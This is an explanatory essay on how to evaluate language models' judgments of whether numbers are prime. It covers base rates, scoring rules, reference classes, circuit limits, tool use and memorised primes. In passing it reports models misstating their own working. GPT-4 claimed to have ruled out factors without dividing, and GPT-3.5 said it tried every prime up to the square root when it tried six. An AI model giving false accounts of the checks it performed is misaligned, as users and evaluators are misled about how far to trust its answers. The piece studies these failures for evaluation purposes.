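In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same models on 500 composite numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all the models were equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor speculated that OpenAI had refined the model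 on fewer primes and more composites after March.

Chen and colleagues prompted the models to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. For 19,997, the March version listed the primes it needed to try and then wrote, without dividing by any of them, that none was a factor. The answer was right because 19,997 is prime. Chen and colleagues later published a second run in which the model wrote down a quotient for each prime. Several quotients are wrong (it gave 645.39 for 19,997 ÷ 31, which is about 645.06), but the answer was still right because there was no factor to miss.

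The same habit leads to a wrong answer when the number is composite. For 4,323, the March version wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder" and concluded that the number is prime, but 3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323. A test that uses only primes can't detect this fault, because a model that reports a remainder for every division will get every answer right.

### Where the primes came from

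Chen and colleagues took their primes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which used them to test whether a model that has given a wrong answer will defend it with claims that it would otherwise reject. The test needed questions where a wrong answer leads to a claim that is easy to check. A model that calls a prime composite usually gives false factors for it. GPT-4, for example, stated that 9,677 is 13 × 745, which is 9,685. Composites would have been of little use because a model that calls a composite prime makes no such claim.

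When GPT-4 answered directly, it was wrong about 374 of the 500 primes. Zhang and colleagues then asked it in a new conversation whether the factors it had given divided the number, and it rejected them for 346 of the 374. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 339 primes and rejected its own factors for 125 of them. Thinking step by step reduced the mistakes to 37 for GPT-4 and 2 for GPT-3.5. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar example from tests of other companies' models, in which a model factored the prime 10,463 as 103 × 101, which is 10,403.

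A default answer could also distort the results of the follow-up questions. The correct reply to "does this factor divide the number?" was always no, so a model that tended to answer no would seem to recognize its mistakes. This doesn't affect the finding that the models invented factors. But Chen and colleagues wanted to measure how well GPT-4 distinguishes primes from composites, which requires testing it on both.

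### Adding composites

A revised version of the paper, published in October 2023, added 500 composites drawn uniformly from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy on the 1,000 numbers was as follows:

| Prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answer directly | 59.6% | 51.0% |

The paper also breaks down the step-by-step answers. Converted from percentages to counts, they are:

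| Version and numbers | Answered "prime" | Answered "composite" | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 500 primes | 488 | 9 | 3 |
| March, 500 composites | 147 | 352 | 1 |
| June, 500 primes | 12 | 488 | 0 |
| June, 500 composites | 1 | 499 | 0 |

The June version called 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite (49.9 + 48.8, which the paper misprints as 99.7). Its responses averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", compared with 638 in March. It had stopped writing out its working, although the prompt still asked for it.

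The March version identified 352 of these composites correctly, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor found that it classified almost all of theirs as prime. The difference is probably due to the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only 906 of the 16,907 composites in the range meet that condition. In a uniform sample, about 82 per cent of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so a model can do well by detecting small factors.

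GPT-4 didn't reliably identify multiples of 2, 3 or 5 as composite. A uniform sample of 500 composites contains about 88 that are not divisible by any of these, but the March version called 147 composites prime. Even if it was wrong about all 88, roughly 60 of its mistakes must have been multiples of 2, 3 or 5, like 4,323. Chen and colleagues inspected its working for eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound, apart from some arithmetic slips. The 147 mistakes seem better evidence than those eight answers, and they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the model often only appeared to do the divisions.

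A much simpler rule does better: call a number prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Of the 19,001 integers from 1,000 to 20,000, 5,068 pass this test, including all 2,094 primes. The other 2,974 are composites that the rule wrongly calls prime, and they make up 17.6 per cent of the composites in the range. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, the rule's expected accuracy is therefore (100 + 82.4)/2, or 91.2 per cent, which is 7 points above GPT-4's best result. But if the composites were Narayanan and Kapoor's, the rule would be wrong about all of them, and its accuracy would be 50 per cent.

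### Three populations

Primes make up 100 per cent of the first test, 50 per cent of the revised one and 11.0 per cent of all integers in the range. The table gives the average Brier score of several forecasts on each population. For GPT-4, we treat "prime" as a credence of 1 and "composite" as a credence of 0, and count unclear answers as wrong. Its scores for all integers assume the same error rates as in the revised test.

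| Forecast | Primes only | Half primes | All integers in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.110 |
| Always 11% | 0.792 | 0.402 | 0.098 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Always 100% | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| 41% if coprime to 30, otherwise 0% | 0.344 | 0.187 | 0.065 |
| 85% if coprime to 30, otherwise 0% | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4, March | 0.024 | 0.160 | 0.266 |
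| GPT-4, June | 0.976 | 0.489 | 0.109 |

Someone who knows only that a number lies between 1,000 and 20,000 should give a probability of 11 per cent that it is prime. On the 500 primes, this answer gets a far worse Brier score than a flat 50 per cent. The Brier score is still proper, but on a set that contains only primes, a probability of 100 per cent always minimizes it.

Which GPT-4 version is more accurate also depends on the population of numbers tested. On all integers in the range, the June version would be right 89.1 per cent of the time and the March version 73.4 per cent. The June version would do better because most of these integers are composite, and a program that always answered "composite" would be right 89.0 per cent of the time. The two versions would be equally accurate if about 23.6 per cent of the numbers were prime.

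### Moving a credence from one population to another

The 85 and 41 per cent in the table are both probabilities that a number is prime given that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. In the balanced set, all 500 primes and about 88 of the 500 composites pass these three checks, so the probability is 500/588, or 85 per cent. Among all the integers in the range, 5,068 pass and 2,094 of those are prime, which gives 41 per cent.

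We can convert one into the other without counting again. Let c be the right credence in a population where a share f of the numbers is prime. In a population where the share is g, the right credence is

c′ = c(g/f) / [c(g/f) + (1 − c)(1 − g)/(1 − f)].

The formula multiplies the weight of the primes by g/f and the weight of the composites by (1 − g)/(1 − f). With c = 0.85, f = 0.5 and g = 0.11, the primes' weight becomes 0.187 and the composites' weight becomes 0.267, so the probability that n is prime is 0.187/(0.187 + 0.267), or about 0.41.

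The formula works only if the two populations differ only in their proportion of primes, not in the kinds of primes and composites they contain. Narayanan and Kapoor's composites break this condition because none of them is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If a test pairs 500 of them with 500 primes, passing the three divisibility checks is no evidence of primality, and the right credence stays at 50 per cent.

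The same correction applies to a model's answers. On the balanced set, the March version of GPT-4 labelled 635 numbers prime, and 488 of them (77 per cent) were. For a number drawn from all the integers in the range, this falls to 29 per cent, so its answer of "prime" was weaker evidence than passing the checks for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. Its answer of "composite" was more useful, lowering the probability that a number is prime from 11 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The same answer from the June version lowered it only to 10.8 per cent.

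If we replace each answer with the corrected credence it supports, the March version's Brier score on all the integers in the range improves from 0.266 to about 0.079. The June version's score becomes about 0.097, almost the same as from always giving a credence of 11 per cent. The March answers were therefore more informative, even though they would have been less accurate on those integers.

The June version of GPT-3.5 overstated its checks on 17,077. It tried only 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, but wrote that it had tried every prime up to the square root, which is about 131. Passing those six checks justifies a credence of about 57 per cent for a random integer in the range, or 92 per cent on the balanced set, but not certainty. The March version answered "No" and then explained why 17,077 is prime. It was marked wrong because the scoring counted only its first answer.

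### What the answers could show

GPT-4's accuracy could have fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent without any loss of ability. Suppose the bettor checks only whether 2, 3 or 5 divides each of the 500 primes. If she starts out thinking the numbers are a random sample of integers from the range, her credence that each is prime is 41 per cent after the checks, so she answers "composite" every time and scores 0. If she starts out expecting half of them to be prime, the same checks give her a credence of 85 per cent, and she scores 100 per cent.

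Adding composites to the test makes it fairer but doesn't fully solve the problem. On the balanced set, the same change of assumption lowers her accuracy from about 91 per cent to 50, much like GPT-4's fall from 84 to 51. A yes-or-no answer shows only whether her credence is above or below one half.

Still, GPT-4 probably changed in more than its default answer. In March, asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 percentage points, but in June this made almost no difference, because the model no longer wrote out its steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before its first word, so it needs written steps to settle harder cases. If they are right, the June version did less computation on each number.

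The revised test shows that, with this prompt, the June version's answers were almost useless for distinguishing primes from composites, which matters to anyone who had built software around the prompt. It doesn't show what the model could have done with a different prompt. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed three hard problems in evaluating language models, the first being that a result may reflect the wording of the prompt instead of anything intrinsic to the model. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether such a model is getting better or worse.

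The test could not show whether GPT-4's uncertainty about primes was reasonable, because nobody asked it for a probability. The settings also hid how close a decision was. Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0.1. This raises the model's probability for each possible next word to the tenth power and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A model that answers in one word, with a 60 per cent probability of "yes" and 40 per cent of "no", will therefore say "yes" about 98 per cent of the time.

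A moderate change in a model's probabilities can therefore look like a complete reversal, though this can't fully explain GPT-4's results, since the March version wrote several hundred characters before it answered. One way to avoid the problem is to show the model a prime and a composite together and ask which is prime, so that a general preference for "yes" or "no" doesn't affect the answer. Another is to read the probabilities directly, which Zhang and colleagues could not do because OpenAI's interface did not provide them for these models.

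## A current language model asked for a probability

Suppose a user asks a language model for the probability that 263,130,836,933,693,530,167,218,012,159,999,999 is prime. This number is prime, and is one less than 32!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 32. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave five AI systems a list of 25 numbers that included this one, and asked only whether each was prime. If one model answers "5 per cent" and another "95 per cent", we have to decide what to compare the answers with before we can say which is better.

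### Five standards

This number is prime, so the right answer is 100 per cent if the only standard is the truth. That standard needs no reference class, and a proper scoring rule applied to this number alone gives 100 per cent the best score. But a model that can neither recall the answer nor work it out could reach 100 per cent only by guessing, and the same guess would be wrong for most numbers that look like this one.

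Of the integers that size, 1 in 82 is prime, so an answer based on size alone would be 1.2 per cent. This is a useful baseline because anyone can calculate it without knowing what the model can do. However, it ignores the last digit, which the model can see, and so gives the same probability to a number ending in 8, which cannot be prime.

The answer changes again if we compare the number only with integers that give the same results on the checks the model can do. The number ends in 9 and its digits don't add up to a multiple of 3, so it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the probability rises to 4.6 per cent. A model that also recognizes the number as 32! − 1 can rule out every prime up to 31 as a factor, since each of those primes divides 32!, and should give 8.0 per cent. This kind of comparison seems the fairest standard for a model that cannot finish the calculation, but it is hard to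 find out which checks a model can do. A person can tell us what she tried, but a model's account of its own checks may be false, as GPT-4's was in 2023.

Another possibility is to use the numbers that occur in training text or in users' questions. Training has already shaped a model's probabilities to fit text, and users want it to be calibrated on the questions they ask. Hardly anyone picks a 36-digit number ending in seven 9s at random. Someone who asks about one has probably found it in an article on primes, so the question is evidence that the number is prime, as it would be from a quiz-setter who favours primes.

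These frequencies are hard to measure, and they differ from one kind of text to another. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) reports that numbers ending in 5 are more common in training text than numbers ending in 7. Apart from 5 itself, every number ending in 5 is composite, so primes may be rarer in text as a whole than among integers of the same size. In questions about primality, primes are probably more common, but so are composites chosen to look prime.

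The best-known trap, a composite that looks prime, is 91. Between 1 and 100 there are 25 numbers that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide, and 22 of them are prime. The others are 49, 77 and 91. Most people recognize 49 as a square and 77 as a multiple of 11, which leaves 23 numbers, all prime except 91. Someone who relied on that frequency would give 91 a 96 per cent chance of being prime. A model's training data probably included 91 often enough for the model to give it a probability of 0, so traps matter mainly for numbers that weren't in the data. Suppose half the six-digit numbers that users ask about are prime, and half the composites are traps that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide. A number that passes those three checks then has a 67 per cent chance of being prime. If the composites were chosen at random instead, the figure would be 83 per cent.

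Text also contains mistakes. If one writer in ten calls 91 prime, a perfect predictor of text would give "prime" a 10 per cent probability after "91 is", although the probability that 91 is prime is 0. *Express Your Doubts* (2025), whose subtitle rejects using such next-word probabilities to model the world, is right about this case at least, and so gives us a reason to distinguish how often the numbers in text are prime from how often people call them prime.

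Finally, we could use the proportion of primes in the test set. Of Rahman and Mishra's 25 numbers, 19 are prime, so 76 per cent is the best single probability to give every number on the list. A forecaster who knows how the researchers built a test should take this into account. But the systems did not know, and a researcher can make almost any probability the best one by choosing which numbers to include.

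### Saying how the number was chosen

The dispute becomes much smaller if the prompt includes, for example, "I drew this number uniformly at random from the integers between 10²⁰ and 1.01 × 10²⁰." The base rate of primes is then 2.17 per cent for the user's question, the test set and the integers of that size. We still have to decide how much checking to expect from the model.

The statement also has to be believable. The number 32! − 1 ends in seven 9s, which happens in only one uniform draw in ten million. If a prompt described it as uniformly drawn, there would be good reason to doubt the description and to give a probability well above 8 per cent.

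Even when the information in a prompt is accurate, a model may not use it properly. Lovering and colleagues tested this with twelve models released up to 2024. In one example, Tommy blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, and the model has to supply its colour. The right probability for red is just over 50 per cent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 per cent. Across about 165,000 questions about coloured objects, GPT-4o mini often preferred the first option regardless of the numbers, while Llama 3.1 8B preferred the second.

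Lovering and colleagues took these figures from the models' next-word probabilities. A model that has learned to choose the likelier colour decisively could still output "about 50 per cent" when asked for a number. Their results are therefore good evidence against treating the probability of the word "yes" as a credence, but weaker evidence about what probability a model would give if asked for one.

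### An immediate answer

How much checking we can expect depends first on whether the model is allowed to write anything down before it answers. If it isn't, it must answer in a single pass through its network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more steps in a row for a longer number.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits of a class called TC⁰ can simulate a single pass of a transformer whose arithmetic has limited precision. A TC⁰ circuit has the same number of layers for every input length, and its number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Each gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1.

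Dividing by small primes is well within the reach of such circuits. To find the remainder when 7 divides 442,537, a network can multiply each digit by the remainder of its place value. From right to left, the powers of 10 leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which gives

7 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 74.

Dividing 74 by 7 leaves a remainder of 4, and so does dividing 442,537 by 7. The products don't depend on each other, so the network can compute them all at once, and it can do the same for other primes at the same time.

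The easiest checks for a model may differ from those for a person, who can rule out 3 more easily than 7, 11 or 13. Many models process long numbers in chunks of up to three digits. A network that receives 442,537 as 442 and 537 could subtract one from the other to get 95. Because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13 and none of these primes divides 95, that one subtraction rules out all three as divisors of 442,537.

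William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington showed that TC⁰ contains division of whole numbers of any length. A circuit for k-digit numbers could therefore try dividing by every prime up to k² in parallel. For a 21-digit number near 10²⁰, that means every prime up to 441, and a number that none of them divides would have about a 23 per cent chance of being prime. For a 300-digit number, it means every prime up to 90,000, but the chance would be only about 3 per cent, which is about 20 times the density of primes of that size.

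Nobody knows whether TC⁰ contains a complete test for primality. The fast tests square a number repeatedly, and each squaring starts from the result of the one before. A number near 10²⁰ takes about 66 squarings, and longer numbers take more, while a model's number of layers stays fixed. But nobody has proved that a fixed-depth circuit can't test primality some other way.

The theory concerns what happens as numbers get longer, so it doesn't limit what a network can do with six-digit numbers. A large enough network could store which of them are prime. The theory also concerns whether some transformer could do a computation, not whether training would produce one that does. The networks that Lowry-Duda trained on remainders were given enough information to determine whether a number was squarefree, but they learned little beyond parity. We can therefore use the circuit results to choose which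 checks to test for, but only an experiment can show which of them a particular model does.

### Written working

A model that writes out its reasoning can read each result before producing the next, so it is no longer limited to a fixed number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including the AKS primality test, if the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input's length. A model with enough space that makes no mistakes should therefore give a probability of 0 or 1.

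Real models have limited space and make mistakes. Rahman and Mishra point out that if each step has some chance of going wrong, the chance of a correct result falls exponentially with the number of steps. The effect on the right credence depends on the method.

Suppose a model tries dividing 442,537 by every prime up to its square root. It never reports a false factor, but it misses a real one 1 time in 100. Nearly 30 per cent of numbers of this size have exactly one distinct prime factor in the range it searches, so about 0.3 per cent of numbers of this size are composites for which it would find no factor. About 7.7 per cent are prime. If the model finds no factor, its credence that 442,537 is prime should therefore be about 96 per cent, not 100.

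With Miller–Rabin, by contrast, mistakes make a failure less conclusive, but a pass remains excellent evidence that the number is prime. Near 10²⁰, doing the 66 squarings by long multiplication and division takes nearly 60,000 single-digit products. If the model gets one in a million of these wrong, it has about a 6 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. After a mistake the final remainder is practically random, so a prime will almost certainly fail and a composite is no more likely to pass. A failure then leaves about a 0.13 per cent chance that the number is prime, instead of 0. If the model gets one product in 10,000 wrong, nearly every number fails, prime or not, and a failure barely lowers the probability from 2.17 per cent. All this assumes that the model doesn't adjust its working to reach the remainder it expects.

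Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning helps. Rahman and Mishra gave five systems 100 problems, including 25 on primality, three times each between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Two of the systems were OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and o1 reasons at greater length. On the primality questions, o1 stayed at the high level it had reached in arithmetic, while o1-mini fell to about the level of the three systems without special training in reasoning. But o1 may also be better in other ways, and 25 questions is a small sample. The paper's model labels are also not fully reliable, since it lists Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, after the tests.

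### Code

A model that can run code can test a six-digit number or a number near 10²⁰ with one line. It should then give a probability near 0 or 1, allowing for a small chance that the program or the machine failed. An answer of 2.17 per cent for the larger number would be reasonable without any working, but from this model it would show that it had not run the test.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied whether models call a tool when they need one. One of their 18 task sets is about primes and offers three tools, one for testing whether a number is prime, one for factorizing a number and one for finding the nth prime. The easy tasks use small numbers such as 17, the medium ones mostly three-digit numbers, and the hard ones five- or six-digit numbers. Each level has 50 test questions.

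Six open models, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, first had to answer without tools. Across all 18 sets, they got an average of 69.4 per cent of easy tasks right, 54.4 per cent of medium ones and 15.5 per cent of hard ones. These averages don't measure how well the models recognize primes, because the other sets include invented historical events and custom codes, which no model could have learned.

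When tools were available, the models used them too often. The smallest made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly usually reduced accuracy more per call avoided on hard tasks than on easy ones. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent when it was asked to reason first about whether it needed a tool, because it described tool calls instead of making them.

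Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict which tasks a model would get wrong without a tool, using the model's internal activations from before it wrote anything. Given one task that the model failed and one that it got right, the classifier rated the failed task as more in need of a tool 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that the network holds information about its own limits that its answers don't reflect.

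Predicting that the model will fail is different from assigning a probability that the number is prime. For yes-or-no questions, the labels are also doubtful, because Sun and colleagues count a task as needing no tool if the model guesses "prime" and happens to be right. A model that always said "prime" would appear to need a tool only for composite numbers.

In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 101 models on newly generated problems from 44 tasks, including sequences of primes. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81 per cent for GPT-5, 15.86 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 43.95 per cent for GPT-5-nano.

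Researchers therefore need to know whether a model ran code, and asking it not to may not be enough. In a later test on number puzzles, Rahman and Mishra forbade code in the prompt. That worked for Google's and DeepSeek's models, but Rahman and Mishra had to switch off ChatGPT's code tool themselves. Their earlier prompt on primality didn't mention code.

### Probabilities that models state

None of these three studies involved asking for the probability that a number is prime, and none reports primality scores for the strongest models of autumn 2026. Two other studies examine stated probabilities where the right answer is known exactly, but neither includes primes.

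*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three small invented worlds with fixed rules. They involve peer review, corporate debt and an AI system that may be leaking a secret. A model reads a memo about one case and gives the probability of an outcome, such as a company defaulting on its debt. The memo leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome, so the exact probability usually lies between 0 and 1.

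If the exact probability is p and the model says q, the penalty is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the expected log score minus the best log score anyone could expect, so it measures only the avoidable part of the loss. Saying 7.7 per cent when the exact probability is 28.7, for instance, costs 0.19.

Sixteen models each saw 25 memos with known outcomes and then judged 300 new cases in each of three worlds, with three repetitions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average penalty on peer review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. More examples did not always help, since the average penalty of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rose on peer review from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. This is a reason to describe in words how a number was drawn instead of relying on labelled examples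 to convey it.

Primes differ from these worlds because a number's digits determine whether it is prime, whereas a memo about a company leaves out facts that no amount of thought can recover. The exact probability for 442,537 is therefore 1, and Dai and colleagues' penalty would compare the answer with the truth.

Suppose we tell a model only that someone drew a six-digit number uniformly at random and found that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. The probability that the number is prime is then 28.7 per cent. If the model gives that answer but does poorly when we show it the digits, it can estimate how common primes are but has trouble checking for divisors. If it does poorly even without the digits, improving its division won't fix all of its errors.

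The form of the question can also change the answer. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The test used 365 versions of 92 problems, each asked ten times, and every prompt contained enough information to calculate the right probability. Jev's average error was 8 percentage points when it judged a statement directly, 11 when it used a ten-step scale from "completely false" to "completely true", and 24 when it had to choose between "true" and "false".

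Porcedda suggests that the true-or-false format hides a third answer, "uncertain", and shows that a correction based on this idea halves the error to 12 points. This explanation fits the data, but the fit doesn't prove that Jev works this way. Errors of this size are a practical problem for primes, because even 8 points is nearly four times the density of primes near 10²⁰. An experiment should therefore use more than one format and check that the results agree.

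### A scoring experiment

Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 numbers uniformly between 10²⁰ and 1.01 × 10²⁰, tells the model how she drew them, and asks for the probability that each is prime. She runs the experiment three times. The model first answers without writing out any working, then with a fixed limit on how much it can write, and then with code. She then groups the numbers by their smallest prime factor. All the primes fall in the last group, because a prime's smallest prime factor is itself.

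The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, that three ideal forecasters would give. One uses only the number's size, one also checks for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and one checks for divisibility by every prime below 100.

| Smallest prime factor | Numbers | Size only | 2, 3 and 5 | All below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or 5 | 2,333 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 to 13 | 749 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 0 |
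| 17 to 97 | 715 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Above 97 (about 217 primes) | 1,203 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 18.0 |
| Average log score | | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.057 |

The model's average answer in each group shows which checks it makes, so we don't have to rely on its own explanation. Suppose it gives 0 to all multiples of 2 and 5, and 10 per cent to everything else. Then it isn't checking for 3, because multiples of 3 also get 10 per cent. Its average log score is 0.090. The best score with only the checks for 2 and 5 is 0.084, which it would get by answering 5.4 per cent instead of 10. So overstating the probability accounts for 0.006 of its shortfall against 0.057, and the checks it didn't make account for the other 0.027.

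The forecaster who uses only size is perfectly calibrated in this experiment, so a calibration chart would not reveal a fault. Dai and colleagues note that such a forecaster loses exactly the information it ignores. Here the loss is 0.048, the difference between 0.105 and 0.057.

The Brier score is a poor tool for this range. A forecaster who gives every number a probability of 0 has an average score equal to the density d, or 0.0217, while one who always says 2.17 per cent scores d(1 − d), or 0.0212. The difference is only d², about 0.0005, because the square of a small error is tiny and most of both scores comes from the few primes that neither forecaster can identify. Chance would often hide such a difference, and the researcher needs about 720 numbers to make the expected gap twice its standard error.

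The log score separates these two forecasters as soon as a prime appears, because giving a prime a probability of 0 incurs an infinite penalty. Its advantage is smaller when a forecaster always says 0.1 per cent instead of 0. Distinguishing that forecaster from the one who says 2.17 per cent takes about 380 numbers with the log score and 790 with the Brier score.

Choosing better test numbers helps more than changing the scoring rule. Among the numbers near 10²⁰ with no prime factor below 100, 18 per cent are prime. On these numbers, a forecaster who says 0 scores 0.033 worse on the Brier scale than one who says 18 per cent, and 73 numbers are enough to tell them apart. Those 73 contain about 13 primes, nearly as many as the 16 among the 720 ordinary numbers. The researcher has mostly removed easy composites, which did little to separate the two forecasters.

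If she asks only about these survivors, she has to change the prompt, because it would be false to say that she drew them uniformly from all integers in the range. She could say instead that she drew them from the integers there with no prime factor below 100. This gives the model the results of 25 divisibility checks, so the test measures whether it knows what those results imply. She still needs the ordinary numbers to find out whether the model can do the checks itself.

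### Remembered primes

Another advantage of the range near 10²⁰ is that a model is unlikely to have seen the experiment's numbers in training. The range contains 10¹⁸ integers, so even if a trillion of them appeared in the training data, those would include only one in a million of the numbers in the experiment. Srivastava and colleagues use the same kind of argument to show that their generated problems are new to the models.

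Published tests often use famous numbers. Sun and colleagues' examples of hard prime tasks include 104,729, the 10,000th prime, and 8,191, which is 2¹³ − 1. Rahman and Mishra's list includes 514,229, a Fibonacci number, and 32! − 1. A model may label these numbers prime from memory without being able to test any number of that size.

A model can legitimately base its probability on memory. If it recalls that 104,729 is prime, and such memories are right 98 per cent of the time, then it should answer 98 per cent. But that answer doesn't show what the model would do with 104,731. To detect memory, a researcher can compare the model's answer for a famous prime with its answers for ordinary numbers of about the same size that pass the same checks, such as having no prime factor below 100. Roughly 62 per cent of such numbers near 514,229 are prime. A model that gives 99 per cent to 514,229 and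 about 62 per cent to these neighbours has probably recognized 514,229, while one that gives 99 per cent to all of them is overconfident.

Partial memories can mislead a language model. Rahman and Mishra found that large primes were the most common source of mistakes on their list, but that size made no difference for primes of the form 2^p − 1. The systems also often called composites of that form prime. This is a clear failure for 2²⁷ − 1, which is divisible by 2³ − 1 = 7 because 27 is a multiple of 3.

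The mistake about 2²⁹ − 1 is more forgivable. Of the 12 prime exponents up to 37, eight give primes. A reasoner that knew this but could not remember which eight, and had no time to look for factors, should have a credence of 67 per cent, and should answer "prime" if it had to choose. The number is 233 × 1,103 × 2,089, and 233 was the second number on the same list. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the system's credence was a reasonable 67 per cent or an unreasonable 99.

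### Rounded answers

Models asked for a probability may give a round figure, as people do. The rounding usually matters little. If the right credence is 2.17 per cent, an answer of 2 per cent worsens the expected log score by less than 0.0001, an answer of 1 per cent by 0.005, and an answer of 5 per cent by 0.011. Checking whether n is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 improves the expected score by 0.029, so rounding to 5 per cent does less harm than skipping those checks.

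But if an answer is rounded down to 0, a single prime makes the average log score infinite. The problem gets worse for larger numbers. Only 0.14 per cent of 1024-bit numbers are prime, so anyone who answers in whole percentages has to say 0 or 1 per cent. Asking "one in how many such numbers is prime?" avoids this.

If a model still answers 0, the researcher can replace the 0 with a small positive probability, but the value she chooses affects the model's score. For numbers near 10²⁰, a model that always answers 0 will have an average log score of 0.15 if she replaces 0 with 0.1 per cent, and 0.30 if she replaces it with one in a million. Lower scores are better, so a second model with a score of 0.2 would rank below the first model in one case and above it in the other. She should therefore choose the replacement value before she sees any answers.
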